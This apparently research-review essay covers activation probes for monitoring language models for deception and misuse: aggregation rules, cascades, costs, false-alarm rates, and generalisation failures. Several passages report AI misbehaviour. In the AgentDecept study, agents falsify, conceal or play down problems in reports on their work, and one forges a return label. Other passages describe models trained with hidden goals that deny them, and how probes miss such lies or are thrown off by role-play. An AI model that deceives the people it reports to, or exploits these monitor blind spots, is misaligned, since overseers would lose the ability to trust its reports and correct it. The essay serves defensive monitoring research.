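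The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. Human review takes at least minutes, so blocking or interrupting an answer has to be automatic, and a false alarm affects a user who did nothing wrong before anyone can review the decision.

Probes are slightly faster than separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 study of low-compute monitors that a probe can score a token while the main model is still generating, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one pass through its own network.

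### From token scores to one verdict

A linear probe gives every token a score, but the monitor has to make one decision. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and ten consecutive tokens somewhere in the middle state a lie. The probe's weighted sum (before the sigmoid) is 3 on those ten tokens and −2 on all the others, and the monitor raises an alarm when the combined score is above zero. A developer could combine the scores in several ways:

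- **Mean:** average all the scores.
- **Last token:** use only the final score.
- **Maximum:** use the highest score.
- **Best window:** average every run of ten consecutive tokens and use the highest average.
- **Running average:** after each token, set the new average to half the new score plus half the old average, and use the highest value it reaches.
- **Score-weighted average:** give a token with score s the weight e^s, so that high scores count for more.

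The table compares this answer with a harmless 200-token answer in which one stray token scores 3, and with a 100,000-token text that contains the same ten-token lie.

| Rule | Lie in 200 tokens | One stray token in 200 | Lie in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.75 | −1.98 | −2.00 |
| Last token | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Best window | 3.00 | −1.50 | 3.00 |
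| Running average | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Score-weighted average | 2.43 | 0.14 | −1.93 |

The mean misses the lie even in the short answer. The maximum catches it at any length, but one stray token is enough to trigger a false alarm. The score-weighted average catches the lie in the short answer but misses it in the long text, because 99,990 tokens with tiny weights together outweigh ten with large ones. The best window gets all three cases right, but it would miss a lie of two or three tokens, such as a wrong dose.

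Longer texts also produce more false alarms under any rule based on peak scores. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a monitor using the maximum token score would flag about 1 per cent of harmless 1,000-token answers and nearly every harmless million-token prompt.

An attention-weighted probe learns how much each token should count, using a second vector, q, to give each token the weight e^(q·h). A token can therefore have a large weight even if its score is low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules for combining token scores on conversations in which a mistake by the model could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The attention-weighted, score-weighted and mean probes did best overall, and the last-token probe was consistently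 poor. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A short lie takes up only part of a conversation, so the mean probe's good result here is not a reason to use it to detect deception.

A monitor that interrupts the answer at the first score above its threshold in effect applies the threshold to the highest score, however it smooths the scores. If a developer sets the threshold for a 1 per cent false positive rate on single steps, and errors on different steps are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. The developer therefore has to set the threshold by the false positive rate over whole conversations or tasks.

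### Training on unfinished answers

Labels usually apply to a whole exchange, but a monitor that interrupts the model has to score unfinished exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's score for it towards 0.5.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic changed the loss so that a probe can score the opening paragraph of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. During training, they average the probe's weighted sums over 16 tokens, then weight the loss at each position by e raised to that average. If the averages at three positions are −4, −4 and 2, the third position gets 99.5 per cent of the weight. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on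 a false alarm, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

The test used about 7,000 attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the threshold set so that the probe refused 0.1 per cent of ordinary chats. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4 per cent of the attempts, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

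### Forecasting the answer from the reasoning

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which gives a monitor time to act. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, cut off the written reasoning after each sentence, and made the model answer from that point. A logistic regression probe took the last-layer activation at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers, and predicted whether the answer would be safe.

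They measured success with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A monitor with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 has an F1 of 0.67. Here the cases to find were the safe answers, which were the minority. These are the F1 scores, as percentages, for a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 tokens of reasoning:

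| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Best monitor reading the reasoning | 52.1 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

The written reasoning can be misleading. In one case the model wrote that a task was illegal and that it should not help, then gave the harmful instructions anyway. Seven computer science graduate students did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Some had picked up on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

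The probe could also predict the safety of an answer up to 50 sentences before the answer came, using activations after 20 sentences of reasoning. A developer could use this prediction to stop a model before it wrote any of the answer.

The advantage over text was less consistent on two other reasoning models. The probe still had the best F1, but a text classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on one threshold. The classifier scored slightly higher on one model (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly higher on the other (61.1 against 54.2). The probe predicted only whether a model would comply with a harmful request. Fomin and colleagues question whether a probe that appears to predict an agent's action detects anything more than the situation the agent is in.

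Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tracked the score across the whole of the reasoning. Their probes are small neural networks that read several layers. When a probe read one token at a time, its score moved by an average of 0.26 from each token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the verdict depended heavily on which token was read. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, last-token probes predicted harmful answers with an average AUROC of 0.72. Averaging over tokens gave 0.91, and keeping the highest value so far of each internal feature gave 0.93.

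The second method gives a stable curve that starts with the request and continues through the reasoning. On average, the curves for safe answers drop visibly around where the reasoning begins. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features of each curve, such as its average, trend and peaks. The second classifier helped most where the original probe was weak. On one set of requests, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.31, and the second classifier reached 0.80 without training on that set.

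That gain is smaller than it looks, because an AUROC of 0.31 means the probe ranked most pairs the wrong way round, and reversing its scores would have given 0.69. The curve classifier also did little better than the ordinary probe on the cases that matter most to the proposal, where the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. These made up 3 to 12 per cent of cases, depending on the model and data. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, each method caught roughly 40 per cent of them.

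### What a probe costs

A separate monitor has to process the whole conversation again, while a probe uses activations that the main model has already computed. Scoring one activation takes about two operations per entry, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. By the estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

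McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with separate language models at detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using artificial conversations, and tested them on medical notes, mental health posts, requests to use tools and other material. On AUROC, the probes roughly matched language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using about a millionth of the computation. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone where a false alarm affects a user.

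Real traffic would probably be harder still, because the test sets excluded ambiguous conversations. But a developer can improve a probe with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run. With more examples, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B itself acting as a prompted monitor.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic got similar results in 2025 when they compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes on requests for help with biological weapons. A linear probe with a running average did better than a classifier that used 2 per cent as much compute as the main model, and worse than one that used 9 per cent. With a plain mean, the probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6 per cent. They gave 0.1 per cent as an illustrative figure for the probe itself, because the true figure depends on confidential details of the model.

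A copy of the main model's final layer, retrained as a classifier, performed nearly as well as a separate classifier with a compute overhead of 25 per cent. This method takes more compute than a probe, with an illustrative overhead of 4.25 per cent, but like a probe it reuses the main model's earlier layers.

### Long prompts in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt, which for Gemini can be up to about a million tokens long. Training on such long prompts takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained most of their probes on short ones and then tested them on requests embedded in large amounts of code.

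| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted probe, best window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

These results follow the pattern of the 200-token example. Averages over the whole prompt miss a short attack, and the running average catches it but raises many false alarms. The best-window rule, with windows of ten tokens, avoids most errors of both kinds. The ordinary attention-weighted probe also made few errors when trained on long prompts, missing 1.3 per cent of attacks and flagging 1.2 per cent of harmless prompts, but this training cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Both attention-weighted probes first pass activations through a small neural network,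 so they are not linear.

Kramár and colleagues scored each monitor overall by a weighted error rate, in which flagging an ordinary harmless prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack. In their detailed results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error, at 2.04 per cent, although they write that one of their probes, at 2.50 per cent, outperformed all the language models. The probes come close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

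The best-window probe still missed 42 per cent of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent of them.

### False alarms in a million answers

If 100 in a million answers are deceptive, a probe like Apollo Research's, with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, would flag 95 of them and 9,999 answers that aren't deceptive, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged answers would be deceptive.

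In general, if p is the share of answers that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is very small, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall from 95 to 100 per cent would add only five real alarms, compared with 9,999 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real at 95 per cent recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, or one false alarm per 10,500 honest answers.

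A second monitor can greatly reduce the number of alarms that people have to review. Suppose it checks only the flagged answers, has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and makes its errors independently of the probe. It would confirm about 86 of the 95 real alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, the review time would fall from about 840 hours to 15. However, the second monitor would also dismiss about nine deceptions that the probe had caught.

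The result depends heavily on the two monitors making errors independently, but both may, for example, react to an alarming topic. If the second monitor confirmed 20 per cent of the probe's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and only 4 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be real.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger monitor

Engineers call such an arrangement a cascade. A cheap monitor screens everything and passes some cases to an expensive one, so the average cost is

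cost = cost of the first monitor + share passed on × cost of the second

In a cascade, a probe checks every case and passes some on to a second monitor. If the probe uses 0.1 per cent as much compute as the second monitor and passes on 5 per cent of cases, the cascade uses 5.1 per cent of the compute needed to run the second monitor on everything. In Anthropic's 2025 study, cascades cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

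The developer has to decide which cases to pass from the probe to a language model. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, accepted the probe's classification when its score fell outside them, and sent the cases in between to a language model. This cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median and averaged the two monitors' scores. Their combination also did better than either monitor alone for the same budget.

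Passing the cases that score near the median to a second monitor works only because half of the cases in the test sets were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the classes. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the answers near the median are ordinary honest ones, and the second monitor would be used mostly on those. For rare misconduct, the developer should pass on the answers with the highest scores instead.

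Anthropic's 2026 system monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it is still answering. A linear probe scores every exchange and passes those above a threshold to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's weighted sum plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges, although the flag rate doesn't show how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a Haiku-based classifier that read every exchange.

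People paid to break a defence that included a probe spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is strong evidence that a probe can work as part of a real-time defence against dangerous requests and answers.

In the same work, the probe's ranking of attempted jailbreaks agreed less with the small text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose each combination's weights on the test data, which somewhat inflates all the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier. A probe and a text monitor therefore seem to make partly independent errors, as a cascade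 requires. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

A cascade can also be built into the probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that starts with a linear score and adds higher-degree terms only when the result is uncertain. Suppose the linear score is 0.4, which a sigmoid converts to 0.60, and the developer accepts only results below 0.2 or above 0.8. The monitor then adds a second-degree term, λ(u·h)², where h is the activation and λ and u are learned in training. If λ is 0.5 and u·h is 2, the term is 2, the new score is 2.4 and the sigmoid gives 0.92, so the monitor flags the case and computes no further terms. On harmful prompts, this method performed about as well as computing every term, and on average it used only slightly more computation than a linear probe. It needs no second language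 model, but both stages read the same activation, so their errors may be less independent than those of a probe and a text monitor.

### The model's own refusal as a rival

When a model refuses a harmful request, it has already flagged that request without extra computation. A probe that reads the request is therefore useful only if it detects harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) compared 38 ways of reading the activations of 15 models with those models' own refusals.

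The researchers used 2,248 prompts whose wording either hid the harm in a harmful request or made a harmless one look suspicious. The median model refused 32 per cent of the harmful prompts and 4.5 per cent of the harmless ones. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught |
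|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, last token of the request | 32% |
| Linear text classifier with the same training examples | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, last token before the reply | 44% |

Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and used this to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It checks whether an activation points more towards the average activation for harmful requests or for harmless ones. With activations from the end of the request, Latent Guard detected harmful requests less well than the model's own refusals did, and a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class did as well as the refusals. Latent Guard caught clearly more harmful requests when it used activations from just before the reply.

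The better reading, however, mostly followed the model's decision to refuse. To show this, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models, A and B, only on prompts that one refused and the other answered. They measured how well each model's score predicted that model's refusals, added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. If both scores reflected only how harmful the prompt looked, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, and the result would be zero. On a separate set of prompts, the result for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Using the probability that the model would begin its reply with a refusal as the score gave 0.45.

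A probe reading that follows the model's decision can still catch more than the visible refusals, because it also detects decisions that the model expresses less plainly. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals worded differently. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from refusals that the list had missed.

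This is a serious objection to using a probe before the answer as a safeguard against harmful requests, because the reading that performs best is likely to fail when the model is fully willing to comply, which is when the developer most needs it. However, given 2,000 examples per class, a linear probe at the end of the request ranked harmful prompts with a persuasive justification better than the text classifier did, by 0.11 in AUROC. Anthropic's 2026 system also reads the answer as it appears, so the attacks it stopped could also have set off the probe at that stage.

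The objection applies less directly to deception, since a model that means to deceive does not refuse. But deception probes have a similar alternative. Asking the model whether it answered truthfully did as well overall as trained probes on the model organisms of Hollinsworth and colleagues. For evasive refusals, a probe reading that follows the decision could even be useful, because it would warn the developer that a refusal was coming. A second monitor could then check the model's excuse.

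### Monitors in use

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to flag cyberattack requests. Like the probes in Anthropic's 2026 system, they are meant to detect when the model gives users dangerous help. They don't test whether the model is deceiving anyone, so their success supports premise 4 more for misuse than for misalignment.

Developers have a growing reason to monitor misalignment in the same way, because a text monitor has less to read when a model writes down less of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

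Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that is much larger than a probe because it consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second reconstructs the activation from that text alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, and after training the text accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among activations. Nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, so the method can reveal things for which no probe exists, such as an unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test.

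The model that translates activations into text is as large as the model it reads and writes paragraphs about a single activation, so using it on every token would take far more computation than generating the answer. It would fit better as the second stage of a cascade, after a probe has picked out the tokens worth translating. The translations also contain invented details. For example, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, its translation may contain the false claim that the text names a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the translations of several neighbouring tokens.

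## How far a probe's reading carries over to new cases

Suppose a developer trains a deception probe on short chats in which the system prompt tells a model to lie about geography. In use, the model may lie about medicine, mislead by omission instead of making a false statement, or deceive without being asked to. It may be an agent reporting on its own work, or it may be fifty turns into a conversation. The developer may also have moved to a different model. Each of these changes is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a probe was trained on and the cases it is used on. Premise 5 is that the probe's reading stays accurate under these shifts.

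A probe that works on one kind of new case may fail on another, because its weights reflect only the differences that occur in its training data. Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 when the model says something it believes is false, and the second is 1 when it has been instructed to deceive. If the training data contain only instructed lies and ordinary honest answers, every lie is (1, 1) and every honest answer is (0, 0). A difference of means gives w = (1, 1), and b = −1 puts the boundary halfway between the two groups. This probe works on any topic, since neither entry depends on the topic. But a lie the model tells without being instructed to is (1, 0), which scores 1 − 1 = 0, exactly on the boundary.

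Some changes of setting harm a probe's performance more than others. Suppose lies score 3 and 2, honest answers score 1 and 0, and the threshold is 1.5. If a new setting lowers every score by 3, the AUROC is still 1, but the probe flags none of the lies. A developer with some honest examples from the new setting can fix this by lowering the threshold. If the new setting instead makes the two groups' scores overlap heavily, no threshold separates them well. Lies can even tend to score lower than honest answers, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

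### Topics and kinds of lie

For deception probes, a change of topic seems to matter less than other changes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They paired each factual statement once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, and dropped the last five tokens so that the probe could not detect whether the statement ended truthfully. They varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, and the set of facts for only 2.5 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0 and 4.5 per cent.

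Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. Their result fits that conclusion, but the training sets all consisted of short factual statements, so the range of subjects was fairly narrow.

The kind of deception matters far more. With the standard instructions, the AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception data sets but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The best result came from a game in which the model must convince the user of something false, and the worst from MASK scenarios that pressure the model to misstate facts it knows. Probes trained on part of each data set scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten cases, so the activations differed between honest and deceptive answers, but often not in the way the general probe had learned.

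Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests this more systematically. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its data sets to test probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained a logistic regression on benchmark-style examples together with 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. For comparison, they trained separate probes on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. These are the AUROCs two-thirds of the way through the model:

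| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same data set |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

At the default threshold, the general probe detected 99 per cent of the lies in the first row and none in the last. Using an earlier layer raised the third row to 0.64 but lowered the second to 0.40, so no single layer suited every kind of lie. A degree-two probe did no better overall. Features from a sparse autoencoder also did no better in a separate test on Gemma-2-27B.

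Reversing the probe's scores would raise the 0.13 to 0.87, but it would also lower the 0.84 in the first row to 0.16, and a developer who didn't know which kind of lie to expect wouldn't know whether to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent a false denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from an ordinary fabrication. A simpler explanation is that the probe had partly learned to detect caution. The false denial resembles a cautious refusal, while in the honest answer the model admits to knowing something alarming, so such a probe would also rank the two in the wrong order.

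The original benchmark also gave an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials, using Llama 3.3 70B. Moustafa and colleagues got a less extreme 0.35 on Gemma-2-27B. *Did you lie?* reports errors in the labels for this part of the benchmark, but random errors would move the AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a value near zero.

### Lies that nobody asked for

In most training data, the model lies because it was told to, but a deployed model that deceives its user will usually do so without being told. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on the other, using Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed set, the system prompt told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, it only described a situation that gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a language model judged whether each response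 was deceptive. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's accuracy on deceptive cases and its accuracy on honest ones. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

The last figure is slightly inflated, because it comes from the best combination of token positions that Luikham tried. Even so, a probe trained on instructed lies kept most of its accuracy on spontaneous ones.

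The example with two entries would produce the same asymmetry. In spontaneous lies the second entry is always 0, so a difference of means gives w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5. An instructed lie, (1, 1), then scores 0.5 and an honest answer scores −0.5, so the probe gets both right. Luikham offers two other explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them would also find the more obvious traces of instructed deception. Or the judge's noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on details of the setting.

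The two settings share only part of their representation. Luikham computed a difference-of-means direction for each setting and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions.

Probes that classified deception by kind transferred much less well. Those trained on instructed cases correctly labelled 99.5 per cent of honest responses in the spontaneous set, but only 16 per cent of fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions. Those trained on spontaneous cases and tested on instructed ones correctly labelled 94 per cent of honest responses, 100 per cent of fabrications and 92 per cent of omissions. A developer who wants a separate alarm for each kind of deception therefore needs spontaneous examples of each.

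Spontaneous deception was also hard to predict. A probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the model answered, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, even when Luikham trained it on spontaneous cases. A probe could detect at that point that Anthropic's sleeper agents were about to misbehave, but those models had been trained to misbehave in response to a fixed trigger.

Apollo Research's probes had earlier also generalised from instructed lies to realistic scenarios, but *Did you lie?* repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

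### Agents that misreport their work

Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that probes trained mostly on chats can detect sabotage by agents, but their agents were told to pursue a hidden task. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were not told to lie. It gave nine models everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added a source of pressure, such as a corrupted file or a message from someone in authority.

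One task was to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own "return label" file, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

A language model compared each agent's report with the record of what had happened, and sorted misleading reports into three types:

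- **Falsification:** a false claim, such as a report that all the emails are gone when the agent deleted none.
- **Concealment:** leaving out a problem that the agent knew about and should have disclosed.
- **Equivocation:** evasive wording that plays down such a problem.

The rate of deception ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 (0 of 472 runs) to 25 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 414 deceptive runs with an agreed type, 343 were falsifications, 69 were concealments and 2 were equivocations.

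Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each type. Because examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, they added artificial dialogues. At test time, they ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and gave each transcript the highest score of any token. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Together, the three probes had an AUROC of 0.943. These are the deceptive runs that they caught:

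| False positive rate per turn | Falsification probe alone | All three probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 7 of 39 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 14 of 39 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 29 of 39 |

The gap between the AUROC and the recall in the first row is serious. The false positive rates apply to single turns, so over the 16 turns of an average job, a rate of 1 per cent per turn could mean about a 15 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Only two of the deceptive runs involved something other than falsification, which is too few to show whether the method can detect concealment or equivocation.

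GLM-4.7-Flash was also reading another model's transcripts, so its activations could reflect only the deception it detected in the text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the deceiving model's own activations would reveal more. A developer could use this arrangement to monitor a model whose weights are secret, but would give up the main advantage probes have over text monitors, which is access to the monitored model's own activations.

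### When the conversation itself changes the reading

A probe can also go wrong within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual answers to yes/no questions from false ones. They asked each question, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and read the activation at that token. Their measure was the margin:

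margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

If a question's factual answer scores 2 and its false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1.5, the question subtracts 2.5 from the margin, and the probe now labels the false answer as the factual one.

Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers. The margin on general science questions became negative. This could mean that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. This made the probe work both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

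The improved probe still failed in other conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it came to describe itself as a god while talking about the spiritual power of chakras. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions on the subject of the conversation. The model's answers also became less accurate, falling from 78 per cent correct to zero on questions about the chakra conversation but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

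Replaying another model's side of the conversation had a similar effect, so the model did not need to have written it. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the readings moved back and forth with the role being played. Science fiction stories had much less effect, despite containing equally strange claims. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and slight in one with 4 billion, which is worrying if they keep growing with model size.

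Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing what it believes. If so, a lie detector built on this direction would miss false claims that belong to the role, and might flag a true statement that contradicts it. If the model's beliefs have changed, its claims are sincere, like those of Haralambiev's Fanatic. Either way, the developer would need another monitor for harmful falsehoods.

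Sturgeon and colleagues found that their truth probe's readings of a persona's false beliefs barely changed. They used a different model and trained it to adopt the persona, so the two results may be compatible, but the difference between them shows how much the size of the effect can depend on the method. Conversation length is probably not the main problem, because readings on general questions remained reliable.

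### Goals that training has hidden

*Did you lie?* tested probes on models that had learned to lie through training. Its 13 model organisms, built from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, had seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some invented citations on questions about AI safety, and others did badly on mathematics questions in English. All mentioned the behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers, and the researchers kept only the runs in which the reasoning clearly showed what the model believed.

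They also tested whether the beliefs affected other tasks. One organism, trained to believe its user was a woman, had to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms trained to hold a belief about the user's gender used the expected gender in 60 per cent of these tests on the older Qwen model and 78 per cent on the newer one.

The researchers tried three detectors that do not read the reasoning. One was Apollo's probe. Another, Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it lied and reads the activation at its yes or no. The third uses the probabilities of the model's yes/no answers to 50 unrelated questions. These are the median balanced accuracies and AUROCs:

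| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, hidden goals | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used the reasoning to choose the test cases. In a comparison of 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to be better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. The results on hidden goals show that we can't assume this trend holds for lies that come from training.

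The probes failed partly because of their thresholds, which the researchers set on ordinary chats. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but an accuracy of 0.52, which suggests that it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often but that its threshold was in the wrong place. The researchers also instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. Apollo's probe did poorly on that too, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even in an ordinary model. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so its decline on the organisms was probably due to their training.

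Hollinsworth and colleagues later succeeded on most of these organisms. They trained on much broader data than Did-You-Lie, which was trained on lies about which country a city is in. They also read six layers instead of one, and compared the scores for a denial and an admission. Probe size was probably not decisive, since their linear probes performed about as well as the larger ones.

The improvement is smaller at a fixed threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe has a median recall of 40 per cent at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, which gives a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69. That is only slightly better than Did-You-Lie's 0.65, even though they set each threshold using the organism's own honest denials, an advantage Did-You-Lie did not have.

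### One broad probe or many narrow ones

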